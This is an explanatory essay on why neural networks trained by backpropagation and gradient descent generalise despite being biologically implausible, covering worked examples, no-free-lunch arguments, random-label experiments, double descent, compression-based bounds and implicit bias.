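# Why neural networks trained by gradient descent generalise well although they are poor models of biological learning

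## The basic ideas of backpropagation, gradient descent and generalisation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network is made of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training changes the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on a collection of examples. The units are loosely modelled on neurons, and the weights are loosely modelled on synapses, the connections through which neurons influence each other.

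Most modern neural networks learn using backpropagation, which calculates how the error depends on each weight, and gradient descent, which then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way usually generalise, meaning that they do well on new examples, provided these come from the same source as the training examples. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains use backpropagation as textbooks describe it, and Francis Crick made this objection in 1989. People therefore ask why networks generalise so well despite learning in such an unbiological way.

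Lecture notes from Northeastern University (2023) trace gradient descent to work by Robbins and Monro around 1950, and an early computer implementation of backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. Backpropagation became popular after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, applied it to networks of neuron-like units and showed that the units between input and output came to represent useful features of a task without anyone specifying them. They wrote that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains" and suggested looking for more plausible ways of doing gradient descent. Engineers kept the existing method and tuned it to large datasets, many-layered networks and parallel hardware. According to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026),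 backpropagation now trains most deep-learning models, including transformers (the networks behind language models), and bears little resemblance to learning in biological tissue.

### Gradient descent on a network with two weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a numerical output *y* and a target *t*, a common choice is half the squared difference, ½(*y* − *t*)². The loss on a whole training set is the sum or average over its examples. Since the outputs depend on the weights, so does the loss, and for each weight one can ask how fast the loss rises as that weight increases while the others stay fixed. The list of these slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. Gradient descent updates every weight by the same formula:

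new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The smallest network that can illustrate backpropagation is a chain of two weights. The input *x* times *w*₁ gives a hidden value *h*, and *h* times *w*₂ gives the output *y*. Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 2, and the target be 2. The forward pass, from input to output, gives *h* = 0.5 and *y* = 1, so the loss is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5.

The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus one link at a time:

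- slope for the output: *y* − *t* = −1
- slope for *w*₂: −1 × *h* = −0.5
- slope for the hidden value: −1 × *w*₂ = −2
- slope for *w*₁: −2 × *x* = −2

The loss has a negative slope with respect to each weight, so both weights should increase. With a step size of 0.1, *w*₁ becomes 0.7 and *w*₂ becomes 2.05. The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435 and the loss is about 0.16. A second step brings the output to about 1.70 and the loss to about 0.04. The procedure is the same in a larger network, except that a unit usually feeds several others, so the backward pass adds up the contributions from each connection.

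The formula for the slope for *w*₁ contains *w*₂. If *w*₂ had been −2 instead of 2, the output would have been −1 and the slope for *w*₁ would have been +6, so *w*₁ should have been decreased. Choosing which way to change the early connection therefore requires knowing the strength of the later one. A computer can look that number up, but a synapse would need some access to the strength of a different synapse further along. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) reports no evidence that the brain shares weights between its forward and feedback pathways in this way.

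One can also estimate these slopes without backpropagation, by nudging each weight in turn. If *w*₁ is raised from 0.5 to 0.501 and the network is run again, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.498, which again gives a slope of about −2. But nudging requires a separate run for every weight, and each run uses all the weights, so the work grows with the square of the number of weights. The work of backpropagation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, as *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) points out. For a network with a million weights, backpropagation takes roughly a million operations, while nudging takes roughly a million million.

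Large training sets make the exact gradient slow to compute, because each step requires a pass through every example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a few randomly chosen examples per step. Suppose the chain has a second training example, input 2 with target 4. At the starting weights, its slope for *w*₁ is −8, compared with −2 for the original example, and the average is −5. If SGD picked one example at a time, its step would sometimes be too short and sometimes too long, but it would be right on average.

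Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss, since it could stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this was rarely a serious problem in practice. They encountered it only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections created paths around these minima.

### Training error, test error and inductive bias

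Training error is a network's error on the examples it was trained on. Test error is its error on examples from the same source that were not used in training, and it estimates how well the network will do on new data. A network generalises well if its test error is low. Training error is a poor guide to generalisation because large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

The two-weight chain shows how far apart training error and test error can be. Repeated steps from the starting point above end near *w*₁ = 0.94 and *w*₂ = 2.14. Their product is 2, so the output for input 1 is exactly right and the training error is zero. For a new input of 3, the chain returns 6. This is correct if the examples come from a source that doubles its input. If the source instead squares its input and adds 1, the training example is the same (1 goes to 2), but the right answer for 3 is 10. The slopes,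 steps and final weights are identical in both cases, so the difference in test error comes only from the source of the data.

The chain outputs 6 because it can only multiply its input by a constant. This restriction is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one solution to another when both fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes biases that rule solutions out, as the chain's does, from softer ones that only rank them. As an example of a softer bias, Wilson takes a polynomial with many high powers of *x*, which could fit almost any set of points, and adds to the loss a penalty that grows steeply with the power. When the points lie on a straight line, the straight line is the fit with the smallest penalty, but the polynomial can still form a more complicated curve if the data require it.

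The bias is harder to locate in a neural network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning system by its architecture, its data, its loss and its learning rule, which includes the starting weights. The architecture, loss and learning rule can each favour some solutions over others, and whether this helps depends on the data.

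Even the 1986 experiments raised the question of generalisation. One network learned facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it got the remaining four right, though four is a very small test. The weights suggest how it did this. One hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people and most of the others ignored nationality, so what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the network had 576 connections for its 100 training examples, though each example specified 24 outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, which mildly favoured small weights.

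### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learner has a bias that suits every problem. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that every learning algorithm has the same average error on inputs it has not seen, if all possible ways of labelling the inputs are counted equally. For yes-or-no questions that error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

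Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no properties: its temperature, colour and smell. There are eight possible bowls. The learner has tried six, and none was tasty. Two remain, and there are four ways to complete the truth table. Compare a learner that continues the pattern and predicts "not tasty" for both with a contrary learner that predicts "tasty" for both:

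| True answers for the two unseen bowls | Error if the learner continues the pattern | Error if the learner bets against it |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | ½ | ½ |
| tasty, not tasty | ½ | ½ |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

A learner that predicted one of each kind would also average one half. The six bowls already tried don't help, because all four completions agree with them.

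The obvious objection is that nobody believes all completions are equally likely. Counting them equally assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones, so it is hardly surprising that nothing can learn under that assumption. Wolpert answered that whoever uses an algorithm must show that it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the equal weighting, and has not done so. They seem to be right. They propose a weaker claim that does not assume equal weighting. For every rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another rule does well. Every learner must therefore have a bias that suits some situations and not others.

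Wolpert's later position is closer to this than the dispute suggests. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) denies that the theorems recommend weighting all problems equally, and stresses instead that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Observing that real problems have structure does not by itself single out any algorithm as the one to use, so an explanation of why neural networks generalise has to name both a bias of the networks and a matching regularity in the data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the networks and the data both lean towards simplicity, in the sense of short descriptions.

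### Why an unbiological rule can still generalise

The phrase "training by backpropagation" covers three things: the method for computing the gradient, the algorithm that follows it downhill, and the function that the trained network computes. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) warns in section 6.5, *Back Propagation and Other Differentiation*, that people often mistake backpropagation for the whole learning algorithm. Strictly, backpropagation only computes the gradient, and another algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent, uses the gradient to learn.

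Most of the biological objections concern how the network computes its gradients. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, lists the need for exact gradients, the use of the same weights forwards and backwards, and error signals that depend on the output of the entire network. It also lists the strict separation between training and use, which is a different kind of objection. Some neuroscientists reject SGD as well, but *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed other ways for synapses to estimate a gradient. Another objection concerns the descent itself. *Curl Descent* (2025) points out that synapses change according to diverse and possibly opposed rules, so a synapse might not follow the gradient even if it had the correct one.

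Generalisation, by contrast, is a property of the final function. Two engineers could start from the same weights and the same data, one using backpropagation and the other nudging each weight in turn to measure how the error changes. Apart from small numerical errors, they would obtain the same gradients, take the same steps and finish with the same function, and so the same test error. The backward pass, which attracts most of the biological criticism, therefore only makes training faster. That speed matters a great deal in practice, since nobody could train a large network by nudging, but it does not explain why the finished function works on new data.

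Asking why neural networks generalise well despite being poor models of biological learning assumes that a learner generalises well because its learning rule resembles the brain's. That assumption needs an argument, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't support it. The theorem implies that a learner's bias must match its problems for it to generalise well, but places no condition on how the learner gets its error signals. A rule quite unlike the brain's can reach a good solution.

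The learning rule may still affect generalisation. If a rule estimates the gradient only roughly, or does not follow it at all, the same network starting from the same weights can learn a different function, which may do better or worse on new examples. This has to be tested by experiment, and the rule's resemblance to biology does not settle the question.

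## Networks can memorise noise, so why do they generalise?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training image with a random one, and standard image classifiers still learned nearly all of the labels. This means we can't explain why these networks generalise by saying that they are only flexible enough to learn sensible patterns. It also means that fitting the training data is not, by itself, good evidence that a network has found such a pattern.

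### The random-label experiments

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained each network on the true labels, then trained a fresh copy on random labels with the same step sizes and other settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network trained on them should get about 10% of the test images right, the same as guessing.

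| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

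All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, so training accuracy is almost no help in telling which ones learned something useful. Random labels slowed training only slightly. The networks could even fit images of pure noise, and they began to fit them sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier for a network to learn arbitrary labels for them.

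The result held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels and scored 0.1% on the test images. With true labels and the same settings it scored 59.8%.

Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons without regularisers, the standard measures against overfitting, such as shrinking the weights or training on randomly cropped images. Adding regularisers raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10, and the large one's from 59.8% to 77.8% on ImageNet. The second gain is substantial, but 59.8% is already far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so regularisers cannot be the main reason the networks generalise.

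In another experiment, only some of the labels were wrong. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones.

### Why the classical bounds become uninformative

Classical learning theory puts an upper bound on the gap between training error and test error, based on how flexible a whole set of functions is. One measure of flexibility, the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, is the largest number of points to which the functions can give every possible yes-or-no labelling. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed points, but never all sixteen labellings of four points.

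Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. To calculate it, we label each input +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the function that agrees best with those labels, and average its agreement over many rounds. A score near 0 means the functions can hardly fit noise, and a score of 1 means they can always fit it perfectly. The random-label experiment is close to a direct measurement of this quantity, with ten classes instead of two.

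Both measures give useful bounds for small models. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives a version of the VC bound in which the average gap is at most 4√(*V* ln(*n* + 1)/*n*) for VC dimension *V* and *n* examples. A linear classifier with ten features has a VC dimension of at most 11, so with 50,000 examples the gap is at most about 0.2. A network that can fit every labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the formula gives at least 13. The Rademacher bound adds twice the complexity to the training error, which gives at least 2 for such a network. Neither bound is informative for this network, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

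Networks of this size can be flexible enough to memorise noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network they trained.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that ordinary training reached the memorising solutions in the random-label experiment. The experiment therefore also answers the objection that gradient descent may reach only a small, simple part of what a network can represent. They also give a more general argument. Suppose even the best possible classifier gets a fraction *q* of new examples wrong because the labels are noisy. A network that interpolates has zero training error and a test error of at least *q*, so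 the gap between them is at least *q* however much data there is.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. They guarantee a small gap between training and test error for inflexible models on data from any source, but leave open whether a flexible model does well on a particular source.

### Double descent

In many models, test error falls and then rises as the model grows towards the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit every training example. Beyond that size, test error often falls again, and researchers call the whole curve double descent. Statistics textbooks used to teach that the curve was simply U-shaped, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019, though Wilson traces it back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

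Lafon and Thomas illustrate this with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. They fit the points with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that can be added together. With about as many coefficients as points, there is little choice of curve that passes through every point, and the fitted curve swings wildly to fit the noise. With far more coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through every point, and the one with the smallest coefficients is much smoother and closer to the original cubic.

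Linear regression shows the same peak in exact numbers. In an example that Lafon and Thomas plot, the target depends on 100 features plus a little noise, and there are 40 training examples. The learner uses *p* randomly chosen features and, when several fits are equally good, takes the one with the smallest weights. Their formula gives these average squared errors on new data:

| Features used | 0 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 100 |
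|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 1.57 | 0.67 |

Up to 38 features, the error is (1 − *p*/100 + 0.04) × (1 + *p*/(39 − *p*)). The first factor is what the learner cannot account for, the omitted features and the noise, and it shrinks as *p* grows. The second factor is how much fitting magnifies this unexplained part, and it rises steeply as *p* approaches 39. Past the threshold, the learner has more weights than it needs to fit the 40 numbers, so it can fit them with smaller weights, and the magnification falls.

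The example also shows that the second descent can be modest. The lowest error in the table, 0.67, is still far above the 0.04 that noise alone would cause, because 40 examples are too few to determine 100 weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes double descent as mainly an effect of variance, which is how much the fitted function would change with a new training sample, and warns that it does not always make larger models better. The second descent also depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, an example of implicit bias.

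### Benign overfitting

Double descent describes how error changes with model size. Benign overfitting is the more surprising fact that a model can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well.

Even a tiny linear model can memorise a wrong label and still generalise. Suppose its training data has ten examples that all belong to class +1, but one is wrongly labelled −1. Every example has a shared feature equal to 1, and a private feature that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum.

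One way to fit all ten labels is to give the shared feature no weight and store each label in the weight of that example's private feature. This is pure memorisation, and the output for any new example is 0. The fit with the smallest sum of squared weights instead gives the shared feature a weight of 0.73, the private features of the nine correctly labelled examples 0.27 each, and the private feature of the mislabelled one −1.73. Its squared weights add up to about 4.2, compared with 10 for pure memorisation. It also fits all ten labels exactly, since 0.73 + 0.27 = 1 and 0.73 − 1.73 = −1. A new example has the shared feature and a private feature whose weight is still 0, so the output is 0.73 and the prediction is correct.

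Sterkenburg and colleagues report a general version of this picture from work by Bartlett and colleagues. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and hardly affects predictions on new inputs. In linear regression, this requires data that vary slightly in each of many directions, which play the role of the private features.

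Overfitting is not always so harmless. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) separates benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, which clearly hurts but leaves the predictions roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, which occurs at the peak of double descent, for example. The partly mislabelled CIFAR-10 experiments look tempered, since every increase in wrong labels reduced accuracy somewhat. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by learning to remove added noise. Overfitting in these models was benign only in the special case that amounts to ordinary regression, and it became more harmful the further they moved from that case.

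Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, examined activity inside fully connected networks as they trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest of their three networks learned only the correctly labelled images during its first 100 passes through the data. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000 before falling again. In the later layers, the average activity for mislabelled images diverged from that for correctly labelled images of the same class. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity close to that for the correctly labelled training images. This resembles the split between a shared and a private part, but such a split cannot fully explain the second fall in test loss. The middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and also fitted the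 wrong labels, yet its test loss never fell a second time.

### Wilson's argument that deep learning is not special

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such large networks are simple. Wilson disagrees, and argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. A flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions will fit pure noise but still find the pattern in data that have one. Wilson's example is a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows for higher powers. It described both simple and complicated curves reasonably well and also fitted pure noise perfectly.

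A Gaussian process, which has no layers of learned features, gives a closer comparison. It starts with a probability for every function, usually higher for smooth ones, and then updates the probabilities to agree with the data. Wilson and Izmailov fitted one to CIFAR-10 with more and more altered labels. It had no training error, and its test error rose steadily, as it did for the networks. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability the method assigns to the training labels before the update, falls as more of them are altered, so it distinguishes real labels from random ones.

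Zhang and colleagues' own results support this. They fitted the CIFAR-10 training data exactly with a related method, a Gaussian kernel, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to the training images. Its test error was 46%, slightly lower than that of their fully connected networks, but their small Inception network had an error of about 14%. Simpler models can therefore also fit their training data exactly and still generalise, but the accuracy of the best networks still needs explaining.

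Wilson does regard some features of neural networks as relatively distinctive, though not wholly unique to them:

- **Representation learning.** A standard Gaussian process uses a fixed measure of similarity, while a network learns one. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to treat them as alike.
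- **Universality.** The same kind of network, the transformer, works on text, images and many other kinds of data. A language model trained only to continue text can make competitive forecasts of numerical series without any change to its weights.
- **Mode connectivity.** Two separately trained networks usually have very different weights, but researchers can find a curved path between them along which the training loss stays near zero. Networks along the path make different predictions on new data.

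### A bound that depends on compressed size

More formally, Wilson claims that an old theorem, the countable-hypothesis bound, already describes benign overfitting. The bound depends on the complexity of the function that training produced, regardless of how many others the network could have represented.

The proof starts with a single function *h*, chosen independently of the data. Its error on each of *n* independent examples lies between 0 and 1. The training error is the average of these errors, and the true error is the expected value of that average. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of the true error exceeding the training error by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²).

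This does not yet cover a trained network, because training picks the function after seeing the data and may pick one that was merely lucky. The bound must hold for all candidate functions at once. To arrange this, give each function a weight *P*(*h*) in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Choose a small total failure probability δ, such as 0.05, and allow each function the share *P*(*h*)δ of it. Setting exp(−2*nt*²) equal to that share and solving for *t* gives the margin for *h*:

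*t*(*h*) = √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

The probability that at least one function's true error exceeds its training error by more than its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. This is a weighted union bound. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function, including the one that training produces, has a true error no larger than its training error plus its margin.

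The weights can come from file sizes. A function described by a file of *L* bits gets the weight 2^−*L*, so ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is 0.693 × *L*. (The file format has to mark where each file ends, which adds a few bits but keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) With 50,000 examples, a network compressed to 8,000 bits has a margin of about 0.24, so if its training error is 10%, its true error is very probably below 34%. At 80,000 bits the margin is 0.74, which is nearly useless. For a network with a million uncompressed 32-bit parameters, the margin is 15, which is meaningless because the error can't exceed 1.

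Unlike the VC and Rademacher bounds, this bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so almost no network that has memorised them can fit in a smaller file. The bound's margin for such a network is at least 1.07, so it gives no guarantee, which is correct because the network's true error is 90%.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one function to a spread of functions. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, a description doesn't need to specify exactly which one was chosen, so it takes fewer bits. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights below 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

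These bounds show that a solution generalises if it fits the data and compresses well, but they do not explain why training finds such a solution. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files, and calls the reason an open question.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related objection that a bound of this kind is tight only when functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code, which depends on both the data and the code. Calling the preference for such functions "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the problem sound like a general principle of good reasoning. What counts as simple also depends on how one describes a function. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with the smallest possible weights and got an error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm of the smallest weights that fitted rose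 from 220 to 390, yet the error halved.

Wilson answers that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most the size of a translation program, typically kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This answer is good for large datasets but weaker for CIFAR-10, where one extra kilobyte raises the margin from 0.24 to 0.33. Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to be right on the main point. The theorem is sound, but a full explanation must also account for why real data have compressible solutions and why training reaches them.

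### Language models and data seen only once

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with three difficulties in extending these bounds to language models. The proof needs independent examples, but neighbouring tokens, the words or word pieces that a model predicts, depend on each other, so the team counted whole documents as examples. The usual loss grows without limit as the probability given to the right token approaches zero. To cap it, they mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction. Finally, the models were far too big, so the team trained a small set of numbers that a fixed recipe expands into changes to all the weights.

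This gave the first informative bounds for language models, covering models with over 800 million weights, and larger models got better bounds. But the models had to be heavily compressed. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) say in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that shrinking models more than a hundredfold severely degrades their performance, so the guarantee covers a much worse model than the one people would use.

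*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) avoids much of this by counting tokens, rather than documents, as data points. It holds the preceding text fixed and examines how the loss would change if the next token were drawn again. Finzi and colleagues tightened these bounds for models that make the best use of a fixed computing budget, which have about one weight for every 20 training tokens.

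Their worked example stores each weight in 3 bits and uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Random guessing then gives a loss of about 11 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the training loss is about 2. The compressed model takes up roughly a ninth of a nat per training token. Multiplied by 11, this contributes 1.2 nats to the margin. Capping the loss adds about 0.5, and variation in the loss and rounding of the weights bring the total to about 1.8. The guaranteed loss is therefore below 4 nats, well under the 11 for guessing.

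Other informative bounds are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active internal features instead of its weights. For the language model GPT-2 Small, it obtains a bound of 14.8 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.4 and a loss of 15.6 from guessing.

The puzzle is different for language models. The small Inception network had 33 weights for every training image and was trained on each image many times. A language model trained on each token once predicts that token before any update has used it, so the loss recorded during training is a loss on new data, and memorising the token afterwards cannot lower it. Repeated passes and duplicated text weaken this argument, and language models can reproduce some training passages word for word. But Finzi and colleagues note that the gap between training and test loss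 stays extremely small when the data repeat little.

A model that guessed at random would have no gap between its loss on the training text and its loss on new text, so a small gap doesn't show that a model has learned anything. We need to explain why the loss on new text falls so far and so fast. Finzi and colleagues connect this to compression through a thought experiment. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text token by token, using the current network's predictions to shorten the message, and both train their networks on each token as it arrives. At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained network. Subtracting the number of bits needed to send the text with the finished network from the total sent gives an estimate of how much information the network absorbed. This estimate is the area between the training curve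 and its final level.

For the Pythia family of language models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. The amount of text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so larger models absorbed less information per token, and the bound improves with size. For models of Pythia's size, counting bits per weight still gives a tighter bound. The estimate also takes the shape of the training curve as given, and Finzi and colleagues say it does not explain that shape.

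## How gradient descent selects among solutions that fit the data

A large network usually has infinitely many weight settings that fit its training data, but only some of them generalise. In a few simple models we can work out exactly which of the settings that fit gradient descent will reach, and these models have shaped most of the theory of implicit bias.

### The smallest-norm fit in linear regression

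A linear model with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5, fits that example whenever *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5).

The loss is half the squared error, so its slope is the error times 1 for *w*₁ and the error times 2 for *w*₂. Every step therefore moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) or the opposite direction. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and each step halves the error. The second weight is always twice the first, and (1, 2) is the only such pair that fits the example.

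This is also the fit with the smallest norm, which is the length of an arrow drawn from zero to the weights. Its squared weights add up to 5, compared with 6.25 for (0, 2.5), 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Moving from (1, 2) to another fit must leave the output unchanged, so the move is at right angles to (1, 2). By Pythagoras's theorem, such a move always leads further from zero.

Zhang and colleagues give the general argument. Each SGD update adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the training inputs (in their span). If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such sum fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm of any weights that do. *Fit without fear* (2021) adds that SGD reaches this solution even with a fixed step size. An exact fit leaves no error on any example, so the random choice of examples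 no longer affects the weights.

The solution gradient descent reaches also depends on where it starts. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient descent on a linear model reaches the fit closest to its starting point. From (4, 0) it would end at (4.2, 0.4).

A small norm can help because the model adds nothing that isn't needed to fit the data. The input (2, −1) is at right angles to the training input, so the training example gives no information about the correct output there. The smallest-norm fit returns 0 for this input, while the fit (5, 0) returns 10. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds the error of the smallest-norm fit by adding examples one at a time and analysing how well the current fit predicts the next one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples.

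But the norm depends on the units of the features. If someone records the second feature in units ten times larger, the training input becomes (1, 0.2) and the smallest-norm fit is about (4.8, 0.96). The first feature then contributes about 4.8 of the output of 5, up from 1. A small norm is therefore useful only if the scale of the features suits the problem. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from regression problems in which a different algorithm finds a different fit.

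### Maximum margin in classification

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy, and neither ever reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, but the predicted class depends only on their direction.

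Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The theorem holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. It requires that some linear boundary through the origin can separate the data, and that the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident.

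The proof depends on the loss falling exponentially as an example's score rises. Suppose two correctly classified examples have scores of 1 and 2. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the first example affects the weights about *e*¹⁰, or 22,000, times as strongly as the second. Almost all further change then comes from the examples nearest the boundary and turns the boundary away from them. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result fails for losses that fall much more slowly.

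The weights turn towards the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. After *t* steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/*t*, but the distance to that direction has typically fallen only as 1/log *t*. Halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why classifiers can keep improving long after their training error reaches zero. According to Vardi, later work by Shamir showed that good generalisation doesn't require training that long, because most training examples have a large margin much earlier.

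The theorem for deep networks is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If such a network reaches a low enough loss, its weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but that direction may not be even a local maximum. The theorem excludes networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, so it does not cover transformers.

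### Low rank and the order of learning

A table of numbers has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and an unknown number in its second. Any value for the unknown number would fit the three known entries. If it is 6, the second row is three times the first, and the table has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Real tables, such as viewers' ratings of films, often have approximately low rank because a few tastes account for most of the ratings.

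Gunasekar and colleagues studied gradient descent on a table written as the product of two matrices, like a two-layer linear network. The matrices were large enough to produce any table. They conjectured that, from very small starting weights, gradient descent finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the strengths of its independent patterns) of those that fit the data. They proved this only for measurements whose matrices commute (give the same product in either order). Vardi reports that others later refuted the general conjecture, and that the evidence now favours a step-by-step search for low rank. The two rules can select different tables. In the small table above, the nuclear norm is smallest when the unknown entry is 1, but the rank is lowest when it is 6.

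The two-weight chain from the first section shows where the step-by-step search comes from. If the input is 1, the target is *s* and the two weights are equal, then with very small steps their product *p* changes at the rate 2*p*(*s* − *p*). The factor *p* appears because the slope for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so a small product grows slowly at first and then speeds up. Suppose two such chains are trained side by side from *p* = 0.0001, one with target 4 and one with target 1. When the first is half trained, at *p* = 2, the second has reached only 0.0014. In a one-layer model, *p* would change at the rate *s* − *p*, and both would be half trained at the same moment.

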